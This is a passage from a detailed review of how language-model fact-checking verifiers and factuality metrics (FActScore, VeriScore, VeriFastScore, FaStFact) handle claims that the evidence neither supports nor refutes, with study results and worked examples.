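The main verifier was DeBERTa, a small language model that classifies text instead of generating it. Qiu and colleagues trained it on each of the first five kinds of evidence in turn and tested it on all five. Each test had 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI examples, and no claim appeared in both training and test data. They ran this main comparison with three random seeds (different random starting points for training) and repeated the most important parts with five.

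Text related to a claim can happen to support or refute it, so two annotators checked 250 close matches and cited passages that a program had selected as NEI examples. They found that 27 (10.8%) were not valid, because 14 supported the claim and 13 refuted it. Of the 223 valid examples, they classed 195 as hard, meaning that the text was related to the claim but not sufficient to support or refute it. The final test used the 54 hard examples that belonged to held-out claims.

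| Evidence in training | F1 on the same kind | F1 on close matches | Hard cases labelled NEI | Wrongly "supported" | Wrongly "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0% | 87.0% | 13.0% |
| Predictable position | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0% | 90.7% | 9.3% |
| Unrelated passage | 0.995 | 0.445 | 21.6% | 57.4% | 21.0% |
| Close keyword match | 0.675 | 0.675 | 69.1% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
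| Cited paper | 0.578 | 0.508 | 67.9% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

After training on placeholders, DeBERTa recognised none of the 54 hard cases. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be as high as 6.6%, but that is far below the 69.1% after training on close matches. The sample is too small to show whether close matches and cited papers differ. Two other small models, RoBERTa and SciBERT, also scored perfectly on placeholders but zero on close matches and cited passages in all five runs of each.

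Evidence length probably explains much of this. In the study, the evidence for supported and refuted claims averaged about 265 tokens (words or parts of words), and the evidence for the hard cases averaged 217. Placeholders averaged 2 tokens and passages from a predictable position about 22, so a verifier trained on either of these could do well by answering NEI whenever the text was short.

A result on single sentences from the settling document also suggests that length affects the label. These sentences averaged only 24 tokens, and the DeBERTa model trained on placeholders labelled 89.8% of 114 such cases NEI, although it had failed on all the longer hard cases. Annotators had confirmed that the sentences were related but insufficient, so the high score on its own would look like real understanding. SciBERT, trained in the same way, got none of the 114 right, so length cannot be the whole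 explanation.

### Why the errors are mostly false support

A verifier trained on placeholders has not been trained to answer NEI when given a full passage, so it in effect chooses between "supported" and "refuted". On the hard cases, DeBERTa gave NEI an average probability of 0.013. Qiu and colleagues call its errors high-confidence misclassification, but it was confident only that the answer was not NEI. Its average probability for "supported" was 0.54. Since it chose that label 87% of the time, its average probability for "supported" in those cases was at most about 0.62.

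Shared vocabulary is a likely reason that models usually answered "supported". *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) reports that claim and evidence in FEVER share 69% of their words when the evidence supports the claim, 59% when it refutes it and 54% for NEI. A model can therefore learn to treat overlap as a sign of support, but a related passage shares many words with the claim even when it doesn't show whether the claim is true. Models also make the opposite error. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* found that they answered NEI when scientific articles supported climate claims from social media, because the posts used slang and the articles didn't.

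HoVer, a dataset whose claims need facts from several Wikipedia articles, provides an example of false support. One of its claims is that Brett Herron's team competes in two named rugby competitions. When Qiu and colleagues removed one of the facts needed to establish this, a verifier trained on placeholders still gave "supported" a probability of 0.981. Nobody had checked by hand that the remaining text was insufficient, so the HoVer results are weaker evidence than those on SciFact.

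False support is not inevitable. After training on cited papers, DeBERTa's errors were more often false refutations. But when they do lean towards support, they make a language model's text look more accurate than the evidence warrants. Suppose that a verifier labels the supported and refuted claims in JSFactCheckBench perfectly, but treats its 559 undecided claims as DeBERTa treated the 54 hard cases. The error rates would then be:

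| Who labels the undecided claims | Undecided claims count as errors | Undecided claims excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 46.5% | 21.2% |
| Verifier trained on close matches | 42.0% | 25.4% |
| Verifier trained on unrelated passages | 28.1% | 22.7% |
| Verifier trained on placeholders | 18.6% | 18.6% |

When undecided claims count as errors, the worst verifier cuts the measured error rate by more than half. Excluding undecided claims hides the problem, because the verifier's false verdicts happen to divide between "supported" and "refuted" in roughly the same proportion as the human verdicts. Reporting undecided claims separately doesn't reveal it either, because this verifier leaves no claims undecided.

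A verifier that confirms claims on inconclusive evidence would do well on a test of coverage that used only true claims. It would confirm most of them, including many for which the search had found nothing decisive, and so make the knowledge source look more complete than it is. To catch this, the test would have to include false claims with related but inconclusive evidence.

### Mixed training and a larger model

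Training on several kinds of evidence helps if the mixture includes hard ones. Trained on placeholders, unrelated passages and predictable positions, DeBERTa recognised 17.8% of the 54 hard cases. Trained on close matches and cited papers, it recognised 77.0%, and trained on all five kinds, 91.5%. The model trained on all five still had a lower F1 on close matches and cited papers (about 0.80) than on the easier kinds (about 0.90), a difference that a single average would hide.

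Qiu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model with 7 billion parameters. Without any training on the task, it labelled 96.3% of the hard cases NEI. Part of that success came from overusing the label. In the main tests, it labelled 45.3% of the examples NEI, when only 34.5% were, and 9.3% refuted, when 22.6% were.

They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 831 examples. Only the evidence for the NEI examples differed between versions. The model recognised 1.1% of the hard cases after fine-tuning on placeholders, 90.0% after fine-tuning on close matches and cited papers, and 85.6% after fine-tuning on all five kinds.

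Both are below the 96.3% from before fine-tuning, but a paired test shows that the model had become better at telling sufficient evidence from insufficient evidence. Each of 114 claims appeared once with evidence that settled it and once with evidence that didn't, and a pair counted as right only if the model labelled both cases correctly. Always answering NEI would score zero. The original model got 53.5% of the pairs right. Fine-tuning on placeholders reduced this to 12.6%, while either of the other mixtures raised it to about 65%.

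These results come mostly from one dataset, and the models are much smaller than the best current ones. Many checkers use a prompted model with no further training, which avoids this failure. The study is most relevant to people who fine-tune a small verifier so they can check thousands of claims with little compute.

The rule that combines a model's verdicts on individual sentences can remove NEI even if the model recognises it. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026), a DeBERTa model compared a claim with five sentences and estimated the probability that each one supported it, contradicted it or was neutral. The rule discarded the neutral probabilities so that unrelated sentences would not outweigh a decisive one. It then rescaled the totals for support and contradiction to add up to 1 and chose whichever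 reached 0.52. The pipeline could therefore answer NEI only if the share for support fell between 0.48 and 0.52.

The pipeline's threshold was chosen on a set of claims with no "not enough information" (NEI) examples, but half of the final test claims were NEI. The pipeline's F1, averaged over the three labels, was 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, prompted with the same sentences, reached 0.79.

### Taking away evidence that was sufficient

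In earlier work from 2022, Atanasova and colleagues took evidence that settled a claim and deleted whole sentences or small pieces such as dates, numbers and adverbs. For example, the evidence that the film *Colombiana* came out in 2011 refutes the claim that it came out on 1 October 2001. Without the year, the evidence no longer refutes the claim.

One study tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are small by current standards, on claims that all three had labelled correctly with the full evidence. It removed parts of the evidence, and annotators judged whether the rest was sufficient in 3,000 cases. All three models had classified the remaining evidence as sufficient in 1,000 of these cases, and the annotators disagreed in 430. All three had classified it as insufficient in another 1,000, and the annotators agreed in 972. An answer of "not enough information" (NEI) from these models was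 therefore much more trustworthy than a definite verdict. The models detected missing dates most often (63% accuracy) and missing adverbs least often (21%). In question answering, *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that language models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the retrieved text was insufficient.

A later version of the test removes the evidence that the model itself cites. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked a verifier for a label and the sentences that justified it, deleted those sentences and asked again, four times over. They used only supported and refuted claims, so a model that relied on the evidence should have changed its label to NEI. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept on FEVER; lower is better.

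| Verifier | After one removal | After four removals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also fine-tuned on claims with evidence removed | 1% | 0% |

The first column overstates the problem, because a document often contains another sentence that settles the claim. By the fourth removal this is less likely, and the models were probably relying on facts learned in training. Ordinary fine-tuning made the problem worse, but every fine-tuning example included sufficient evidence, so NEI was never the correct answer.

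The last row shows that training can fix this. Deng and colleagues paired each claim with the same document minus the decisive sentences and trained the model to answer NEI. The result also held on three other datasets, including SciFact. However, all the tests, like the training, used documents with sentences removed. Qiu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the model would do as well when given a close match from a different document.

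### Tests of newer models

Newer models abstain more readily when evidence is missing, sometimes too readily. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* gave models 300 AVeriTeC claims with evidence written for other claims on similar topics. Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters still gave a definite verdict on 43 of them, and the 27-billion-parameter version did so on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the reference label (27 of 43 and 17 of 21), so the models may have known the answer or found something useful in the passages.

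When the packet included the annotators' evidence, the larger model answered NEI to 59 of the 105 supported claims. One of these claims named two men who had thrown bacon at a mosque and received eight months in jail. The evidence described the attack and the jail sentence but didn't name the men, so the larger model answered NEI. This followed the prompt, which asked for evidence of the whole claim. The smaller model accepted the claim, as the annotators had.

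Another model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, was right on 42 of the 45 NEI claims but only 19 of the 105 supported ones. High accuracy on NEI claims can therefore come from a general tendency to answer NEI, as it partly did for Qwen2.5. All the models ran with reasoning switched off and used a prompt developed for the 9-billion-parameter model, which may have put the others at a disadvantage.

The study also tried a procedure in which some model calls proposed quotations and another audited them. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The proposers quoted an unrelated passage that mentioned a prank website called React 365 as refuting the claim, and the auditor agreed, apparently misled by the shared number. When the same model and its larger version judged the passages in a single step, both abstained.

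Some models do very well when they have the whole source. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven language models the full text of New York court decisions and tested them on 3,396 claims about those decisions. The best model reached an accuracy of 0.97. Across the models, missing support was harder to detect than contradiction, and plausible citations of precedents that the decision never mentioned caused the largest drop in performance.

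The benchmark labels such claims "Not Found", but the full decision contains everything the court cited, so "refuted" would be a reasonable answer. Some of the drop may therefore reflect this choice of label, although Demir and Canbaz also found that models marked unsupported claims as supported.

Success at checking documents may not carry over to other tasks. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removed one necessary example from each of 106 linguistic puzzles and told models to abstain if the remaining information was not enough. GPT-5.4 abstained on 2 of the puzzles, Gemini on 6 and Claude on 30. Even Claude's abstentions did not correspond to how badly the deletion had damaged the puzzle.

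## FActScore: counting every unsupported claim as an error

A metric that counts both refuted and undecided claims as errors doesn't need a checker that can distinguish between them. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced FActScore, a widely used metric of this kind. It is the share of the facts in a generated text that a chosen knowledge source supports. They used it to score short biographies against English Wikipedia.

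### How the score works

The first step is to split the biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each contain one piece of information. Min and colleagues chose this unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. For a biography y,

f(y) = supported facts in y / all facts in y

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answered. All facts in a biography have equal weight, and so do all biographies in the average.

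Suppose a model writes a biography of an obscure engineer that makes ten claims. Her Wikipedia page supports six, contradicts one and has no information on the other three. FActScore counts those three as errors, along with the contradicted claim, so the biography scores 60%. Leaving the three out would give 6/7, or 86%.

Under the guidelines, annotators were to mark a fact "Not-supported" both when Wikipedia showed it to be incorrect and when they could not verify it. Min and colleagues justify this by defining truth relative to a source. Sources can conflict, so they ask whether a source that users trust supports a fact, instead of whether the fact is true in general.

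Under this definition, the score requires no assumption about whether undecided facts are true. But Min and colleagues treat one minus the score as an error rate when they report that error rates are higher for rarer people. That conclusion follows only if Wikipedia contains most of the true facts that models state about such people.

### Results for three models

The human study covered 183 people with Wikipedia pages, drawn evenly from five levels of rarity and four world regions. Min and colleagues prompted InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which also searches the web, with "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. Freelance fact-checkers labelled the facts. On the tenth of the data that two fact-checkers labelled, they agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on the model.

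| Model | FActScore | Score if irrelevant facts are left out | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | **42.5%** | 49% | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| ChatGPT | **58.3%** | 65% | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% |
| PerplexityAI | **71.5%** | 85% | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% |

Newer models make far fewer errors. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives a rate of 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking on the FActScore prompts. The rate is 1.0% in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The charts don't show how OpenAI counted undecided claims, so these rates are not directly comparable with the figures above.

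The "irrelevant" label mostly applies to facts that depend on an unsupported one. For example, a model wrote that Ylona Garcia had appeared in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera*. The annotators found no support for the role, so they labelled the fact that the programme is a TV show irrelevant, whether or not it was true. Irrelevant facts still count in the denominator, so one unsupported role lowers the score twice. If Garcia did have the role and Wikipedia omitted it, the model loses credit for two true facts.

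PerplexityAI also copied search results that had nothing to do with the person, such as facts about William Estes in a biography of John Estes. About a quarter of its biographies contained such sentences. This fault differs from inventing facts, and it helps explain why PerplexityAI's score rises most when irrelevant facts are left out.

FActScore averages only over the prompts a model answers. If declined prompts counted as zero, ChatGPT's score would fall from 58.3% to 50.0%. Excluding them favours a model that declines when it knows little about someone, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts per response alongside the score.

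Including refusals can distort the result in the other direction, because a splitter turns their sentences into claims too. *It's All Training* (2026) used a similar method to test a small model on 600 Wikipedia subjects, and the model declined to answer on 401 of them. Its precision among decided claims was 61.7% on the subjects it attempted but 76.7% with the refusals included, because the refusals consisted mostly of claims about what the model itself knew.

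### Inferring falsehood from what a page leaves out

To see what the "Not-supported" label contained, Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's facts that had received it.

| Finding | Facts out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A Wikipedia sentence contradicts the fact | 13 (43%) |
| The page as a whole suggests the fact is wrong | 7 (23%) |
| The statement is subjective | 5 (17%) |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 (10%) |
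| The fact is irrelevant | 1 (3%) |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent | 1 (3%) |

One of the 13 contradicted facts was that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been the International League's pitcher of the year. According to Wikipedia, he was its pitcher of the week.

Min and colleagues call the seven cases in the second row "page-level contradiction", but the contradiction is often inferred from something missing from the page. In one case, the claim is that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her page doesn't mention the film, and the film's page doesn't mention her. Wikipedia usually records an actor's notable films in both places, so coverage of such claims is high and the omission is strong evidence that the claim is false. Under FEVER's guidelines, annotators could not have refuted this claim, because a list of films did not rule out another role.

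Another of the seven claims is that the actor Kang Ji-hwan donated money to various charities. His page mentions no donations, but biographies often omit them, so this omission is much weaker evidence against the claim. FActScore gives both claims the same label, and the audit also puts them in the same category. *LLMpedia* (2026) instead tells its checker never to treat missing evidence as refutation, which would leave both claims undecided.

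The audit therefore found direct contradictions for fewer than half of the unsupported facts. The proportion may differ for other models, since PerplexityAI writes from search results and the sample was small. The three annotation errors show that even people who could open any Wikipedia page sometimes missed the evidence. In one case, the subject's page did not mention that he had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, but the newspaper's page did.

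### Why scores fall for rare people

ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often to 16% for the rarest. Min and colleagues measured rarity by how often a person appears in Wikipedia or how many views their page gets, whichever is higher. Little-read pages are often short, so a checker tends to find less evidence about rarer people.

Let p be the share of a model's claims that are true, and c the coverage of those true claims. If the checker never supports a false claim, the expected support rate is p × c. A fall in that rate from 80% to 16% could mean that p fell from 0.8 to 0.16 while c stayed at 1, that c fell from 1 to 0.2 while p stayed at 0.8, or that both fell. PerplexityAI's score also dropped by half for the rarest people, but this doesn't show whether p or c fell, because a model that searches the web can find true facts that Wikipedia lacks.

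A second audit gives some idea of the size of each effect. Min and colleagues searched the web for evidence of 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT had written about people in the two rarest groups, and confirmed three. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which they found in Google Books but not in Wikipedia. With only 30 facts, the share of all such facts that could be confirmed this way could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

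For the rarest people, 84% of facts earned no credit. If 10% of those were true, the share of true facts would be about 24% instead of 16%. At the top of the interval, it would be just under 40%. Both figures are far below 80%, so thin pages probably explain only part of the fall. The calculation is rough, because it applies a result from the two rarest groups to the rarest alone and treats irrelevant facts like other unsupported ones. It also relies on the web search, which did not confirm the other 27 facts, though some may be true without appearing online.

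The same figures suggest that Wikipedia's coverage of the true facts was about 0.66, with a range of roughly 0.42 to 0.90. Incomplete coverage matters more for accurate models. If coverage is 0.66 and 90% of a model's claims are true, its FActScore will be only 59%, and about three quarters of its unsupported claims will be true. The finding that 3 in 30 unsupported facts were true therefore can't justify treating a better model's unsupported claims as errors.

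*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison and found more missing evidence. It checked the same biographies by Llama 3.1 8B against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Of an average of 27.6 claims per biography, the web supported 12.0 and the article 5.5. The average share of supported claims per biography was 35.1% with web search and 14.0% with the article. So at least 6.5 of the 22.1 claims that the article did not support, or about 29%, had support on the web.

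That is higher than 3 in 30, but the two results are not fully comparable. Amatya and colleagues included people at all levels of rarity and searched only the subject's own article, whereas the annotators in 2023 could open other pages. Up to 1.4 of the extra claims were true but irrelevant to the person. The automatic checker also made mistakes. In a sample where two people agreed on the right label, they confirmed only 78% of its verdicts that the Wikipedia article did not support a claim, so some of the 29% was in the article.

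Short articles cause the same problem in other languages. *Multi-FAct* (2024) found that the error in estimated FActScores was larger when the Wikipedia article used as evidence was shorter.

There is also direct evidence that models make more errors about rare subjects. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) applied a version of FActScore to English texts about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. GPT-5 scored 74% to 88% on popular subjects, depending on the category, and 50% to 63% on rare ones. Braslavski and colleagues had excluded very short pages for offering too little evidence, so such pages can't explain the gap.

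They also compared the river lengths in the texts with those in Wikidata. This test avoids undecided claims because it uses only lengths that the database records. The average error rose from 7% for popular rivers to 63% for rare ones with Llama, and from 3% to 80% with Qwen. For GPT-5 it rose from 10% to 17%, although it was only 4% for moderately popular rivers. Wikidata has errors too, such as a length of 1.6 miles for the Chicago River, but they would have to be concentrated among rare rivers to produce the increases for the two smaller models, Llama and Qwen.

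When Braslavski and colleagues used search to give the checker more Wikipedia pages, the two smaller models' scores on rare subjects rose by only one to five percentage points. Some facts gained support, such as GPT-5's claim that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rain. But the checker read only five paragraphs per fact, so text from the extra pages could displace more useful evidence. GPT-5's scores on popular subjects fell by 8 to 12 points, which suggests that this happened often. The small gains on rare subjects therefore don't show that those subjects' Wikipedia pages were nearly complete.

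### Automatic scoring and later versions

Human labelling cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic checkers. The basic version retrieves five passages from the subject's page, gives them to a language model along with the fact, and asks "True or False?". It has no label for undecided or irrelevant facts. With the best version for each model being scored, the estimated FActScore was within two percentage points of the human score.

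Such a close match is possible even if many individual verdicts are wrong, because facts wrongly marked as supported can offset facts wrongly marked as unsupported. Min and colleagues examined 30 errors by a version that used ChatGPT as the judge. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the fact. For example, a checker may need the entire page to conclude that an actor was not in a film, because the role could be mentioned outside the five retrieved passages.

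Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, replaced the commercial models with open ones but kept the true-or-false question and still divided by all facts. Their scores are lower than the original automatic ones. GPT-4, for example, scores 50%, compared with 73% and 60% in the two original versions. Across ten models, the correlation with each original version is above 0.99. The open models therefore rank systems in nearly the same way, but this doesn't show that the ranking is right, since all three versions count undecided facts as errors.

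*It's All Training* uses a checker that labels each fact as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. The paper reports both precision, which is the supported share of facts labelled either supported or contradicted, and the support rate, which is the supported share of all facts. It uses the name FActScore only for the support rate. The ranking of its three largest models, tested on 500 Wikipedia subjects, depends on which measure is used.

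| Model | Contradicted | Inconclusive | Precision among decided claims | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7.0% | 59.9% | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 7.6% | 55.5% | 82.9% | 38.3% |
| Baguettotron-MoE | 10.3% | 43.6% | 81.7% | 46.3% |

Baguettotron-MoE, the paper's own model, has the highest support rate and the highest share of contradicted facts. It also has the lowest precision, although the differences in precision are within the margin of error.

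Baguettotron-MoE's high support rate is probably due in part to the choice of evidence. Its developers trained it on text generated from passages in these same Wikipedia articles, and the checker used those passages as its reference. For most articles, the passages came only from the introduction, so a model trained on the wider web could state a true fact from later in the article and get an inconclusive verdict. The evidence therefore probably covered a larger share of Baguettotron-MoE's claims than of the other two models' claims.

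The paper also tested Baguettotron-MoE and OLMoE on the 600 subjects outside Baguettotron-MoE's training articles, this time using full articles as evidence. On the subjects each model attempted, OLMoE had a higher support rate (43% against 27%) and higher precision (81% against 62%). The models did not attempt the same subjects, since Baguettotron-MoE declined 67% of the 600 and OLMoE declined 7%.

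## VeriScore: removing uncheckable claims before scoring

FActScore was built for biographies, which consist almost entirely of factual statements. Answers to everyday questions also contain advice, comparisons and opinions, and a metric that counts every unsupported statement as an error penalises these too. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes a metric that removes uncheckable content before scoring. The metric then merges contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" class, so inconclusive claims still count as errors.

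### Which statements become claims

VeriScore extracts only what Song and colleagues call verifiable claims. Each claim describes "a single event or state with all necessary modifiers", such as the time and place that identify the event or state. An event is a change of state, such as the founding of a company. Westborough being a town in Worcester, Massachusetts, is an example of a state.

VeriScore's extractor, originally GPT-4, works through a text one sentence at a time. It also receives the question, up to three earlier sentences and one later one, so it can replace pronouns with names. Its instructions exclude stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions and advice. For example, it should ignore a statement that the pigment betacyanin is like a superhero cape. GPT-4's short stories yielded 0.03 claims per sentence, while its continuations of non-fiction books yielded 2.31.

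Three annotators compared VeriScore's lists of claims with those of SAFE, an earlier metric that also checks claims with Google Search. They preferred SAFE's list in 26 of 360 judgements. The comparison may have been slightly unfair to SAFE because it left out SAFE's final step, which removes irrelevant claims. But in a separate test on five texts, 58% of the claims removed by that step were relevant.

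### How a claim gets its verdict

VeriScore searches Google for each claim and gives the judge the titles, links and snippets (short extracts) of up to ten results. The verdict depends on the parts of the claim. For example, "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" has three parts: who founded the company, when and where.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | For every part, at least one result supports it and none contradicts it |
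| Contradicted | For at least one part, some result contradicts it and none supports it |
| Inconclusive (a) | For at least one part, no result supports or contradicts it |
| Inconclusive (b) | For at least one part, some results support it and others contradict it |

A claim can meet more than one of these conditions. If the results gave a different founding year and did not mention California, the NVIDIA claim would be both contradicted and inconclusive. This does not affect the score, because the two labels are merged, but the number of claims under each label depends on how annotators handle such cases.

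Because every part of a claim needs support, coverage falls as claims get longer. If a search confirms each true part 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will confirm only 66% of true claims with four parts. In samples that Song and colleagues compared, claims from FActScore's biographies averaged 7 words and claims from GPT-4's answers to general questions averaged 12. Splitting a long claim doesn't always help. For example, one claim was that a championship victory "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Separate evidence of the victory and the reputation would not show that the victory strengthened the reputation.

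### The human study behind the merger

Three annotators labelled 320 claims using only the search results. All three labelled 50 of the claims and agreed unanimously on 82% of those. Of the 320 claims, they found 176 supported (55%), 9 contradicted (2.8%) and 135 inconclusive (42.2%). In 128 of the inconclusive cases, the results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim, and in the other 7 the results conflicted.

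| Rule for inconclusive claims | Error rate on the 320 claims |
|---|---|
| Count them as errors (VeriScore's rule) | 45.0% |
| Count each as half an error | 23.9% |
| Exclude them | 4.9% |
| Report them separately | 2.8% contradicted, 42.2% inconclusive |

The first rule gives an error rate about nine times as high as the third. On Niwa and colleagues' Japanese benchmark, the same change of rule roughly doubled the rate. Of the 144 claims that VeriScore's rule would count as errors here, 94% were inconclusive, so its error rate here almost entirely reflects a lack of clear support in ten search results.

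Song and colleagues examined the 15 claims that all three annotators had labeled inconclusive to find out why. Some were too general, such as "Martha had passed away", and the extractor should have removed them as uncheckable. Another in this group was the claim that a systematic review on sex differences in the effects of nicotine appeared in a certain journal in 2019. The annotators objected that it didn't identify the review, but one could check the journal's contents for that year to see whether such a review appeared.

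In the other cases, the results did not mention part of the claim or did not confirm the connection between its parts. One claim was that Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab intended to create positive behaviour change. Only one of the ten results gave any hint that a lab of that name existed, and none described this aim.

### Are the inconclusive claims false?

Song and colleagues merged the labels because contradictions were rare. The reason is practical, since nine examples are too few to test whether a judge recognises contradictions. Three of the four models they tried as judges also matched the annotators slightly better with two labels than with three. But the best result came from GPT-4o with three labels, which the researchers merged afterwards (an F1 of 0.841, against 0.813 with two). They could therefore have kept the labels separate without using a less accurate judge.

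Contradictions may be rare because the models made few false claims or because search snippets seldom refute false ones (low d), so their rarity does not show that inconclusive claims are false. The share of the 320 claims that are not true depends on coverage. If all the supported verdicts are right, it is 39% with coverage of 0.9, 21% with 0.7 and 8% with 0.6.

Song and colleagues also tried to settle 15 randomly chosen inconclusive claims by reading the full web pages and searching further. Two were too vague to check. A full page confirmed one, that Google Angular supports dependency injection, because a notice at the bottom listed Google as the software's maintainer. A popular science article weakly contradicted another, about chemical reactions in batteries. The researchers could not settle the remaining 11, so this check gives little reason to treat inconclusive claims as mostly true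 or mostly false.

VeriScore counts at least some true claims as errors. In a later sample of 40 unsupported claims by GPT-4o, none had direct evidence against it. One was that placing additional locomotives along a long train distributes the pulling force more evenly. A search result made the same point about "DPUs", a term for such locomotives, but the judge did not connect the two. Song and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell from snippets whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination.

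Other projects keep the labels separate. The annotator instructions in *VeriTrail* (2025), which compares claims with a given set of documents, state that a lack of evidence does not make a claim refuted. The metric in *ElementCheck* (2026) defines its verdicts in almost the same words as VeriScore but keeps "not enough evidence" as a separate label.

### How filtering changes the score

VeriScore combines the share of claims that are supported with a measure of how many supported claims the text contains. Let C be the number of extracted claims and S the number supported. K is the median number of claims extracted from all the models' responses to prompts of the same kind. Then:

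precision P = S / C

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

When S is at most K, this simplifies to 2S / (C + K). A model's VeriScore for a kind of prompt is the average F1@K of its responses.

Of the ten claims in the obscure engineer's biography, six are supported, one is contradicted and three are inconclusive. With a K of 8, the precision is 0.6, the recall is 0.75 and the F1@K is 0.667. The biography also calls her a gifted teacher, which is uncheckable. The table shows how the score depends on how that statement and the inconclusive claims are handled.

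| Treatment | S | C | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor drops "gifted teacher" | 6 | 10 | 0.667 |
| Extractor keeps it and the search doesn't confirm it | 6 | 11 | 0.632 |
| Extractor drops it and the search confirms one more claim | 7 | 10 | 0.778 |
| Extractor drops it and the scorer excludes inconclusive claims | 6 | 7 | 0.800 |

A vague statement carries no penalty if the extractor drops it, but counts as a full error if the extractor keeps it and the search finds no support. The measured error rate therefore depends partly on what the extractor keeps. The scoring also favours vague writing. A model that might name the wrong medal could write instead that the engineer's work was widely admired. This would not raise recall, but it would avoid the loss of precision that comes from naming a medal the search can't confirm.

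A true claim left inconclusive lowers both precision and recall, because only supported claims count towards K. Longer answers also tend to have higher recall. On short factual questions, 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims and 72.7% of Claude 3 Haiku's were supported, but Haiku had the higher VeriScore (77.9 against 58.2), largely because it made more claims per answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which also uses a factuality score as a training reward, instead reports precision and the number of supported claims separately.

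### VeriFastScore: learning the merged label

VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to score a response. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, made scoring 6.6 times faster by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass. The search for evidence happens before the claims are extracted, so it uses whole sentences from the response as queries.

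The model learned from VeriScore's verdicts and has only two labels. It labels a claim "unsupported" whether the evidence contradicts a detail or doesn't mention it, so users can't tell from its output how many claims were contradicted. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 across responses and 0.94 across 12 language models, but this shows only that it reproduces VeriScore, including any errors caused by combining the two kinds of unsupported claim.

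VeriScore and VeriFastScore sometimes differ in what they extract as a claim. One response contained a letter quoting Admiral Chester Nimitz on courage. VeriScore found no verifiable claim in it, so the quotation did not lower the score. VeriFastScore extracted the claim that Nimitz had said these words and labelled it unsupported, which counted as an error. VeriFastScore's extraction seems better here, since whether someone said something can be checked, but it produced the lower score.

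Filtering also misses some unverifiable claims. The first author reviewed 401 of VeriFastScore's claims and judged about 10% unverifiable, mostly because the original response lacked names, dates or other details. About 8.5% of the verdicts were wrong given the evidence, and 76% of those errors marked an unsupported claim as supported.

VeriFastScore also changes recall to min(C / K, 1), where C counts all extracted claims, supported or not, so unsupported claims can raise a score. If K is 8 and a response makes two claims, both supported, precision is 1, recall is 0.25 and F1@K is 0.40. Adding two invented claims lowers precision to 0.5 but raises recall to 0.5, so F1@K rises to 0.50. Under VeriScore's formula, it would fall from 0.40 to 0.33.

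### FaStFact: reading the whole page

Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *FASTFACT* that snippets often leave claims undecided even when the web has enough evidence to settle them. In their study, snippets averaged 23.75 words and full pages averaged 7,054. In their system, FaStFact, a language model first judges claims from its own knowledge if it is confident enough. For the rest, the system downloads the pages found by a search and gives the judge the most relevant passages.

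FaStFact illustrates the difference between snippets and full pages with the claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. The snippets gave growth figures for scattered years, and the verdict was "not enough evidence". A full page had a table showing sales of 297 million phones in 2010 and 1,424 million in 2015, and FaStFact correctly refuted the claim. The judge's reasoning was that growth had varied from year to year. The figures also refute the claim if 27% is meant as an average, since they imply average growth of about 37%.

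This is only one example, and Wan and colleagues do not report how many verdicts change when only the snippets are replaced with full pages. In Song and colleagues' own check, full pages settled only one of their 15 inconclusive claims, but with so few claims, the true proportion could be as high as about 30%.

The human labels in FaStFact's benchmark are another reason to doubt that contradictions are always rare. Annotators checked claims from 400 responses by four models, using passages from full pages or their own searches.

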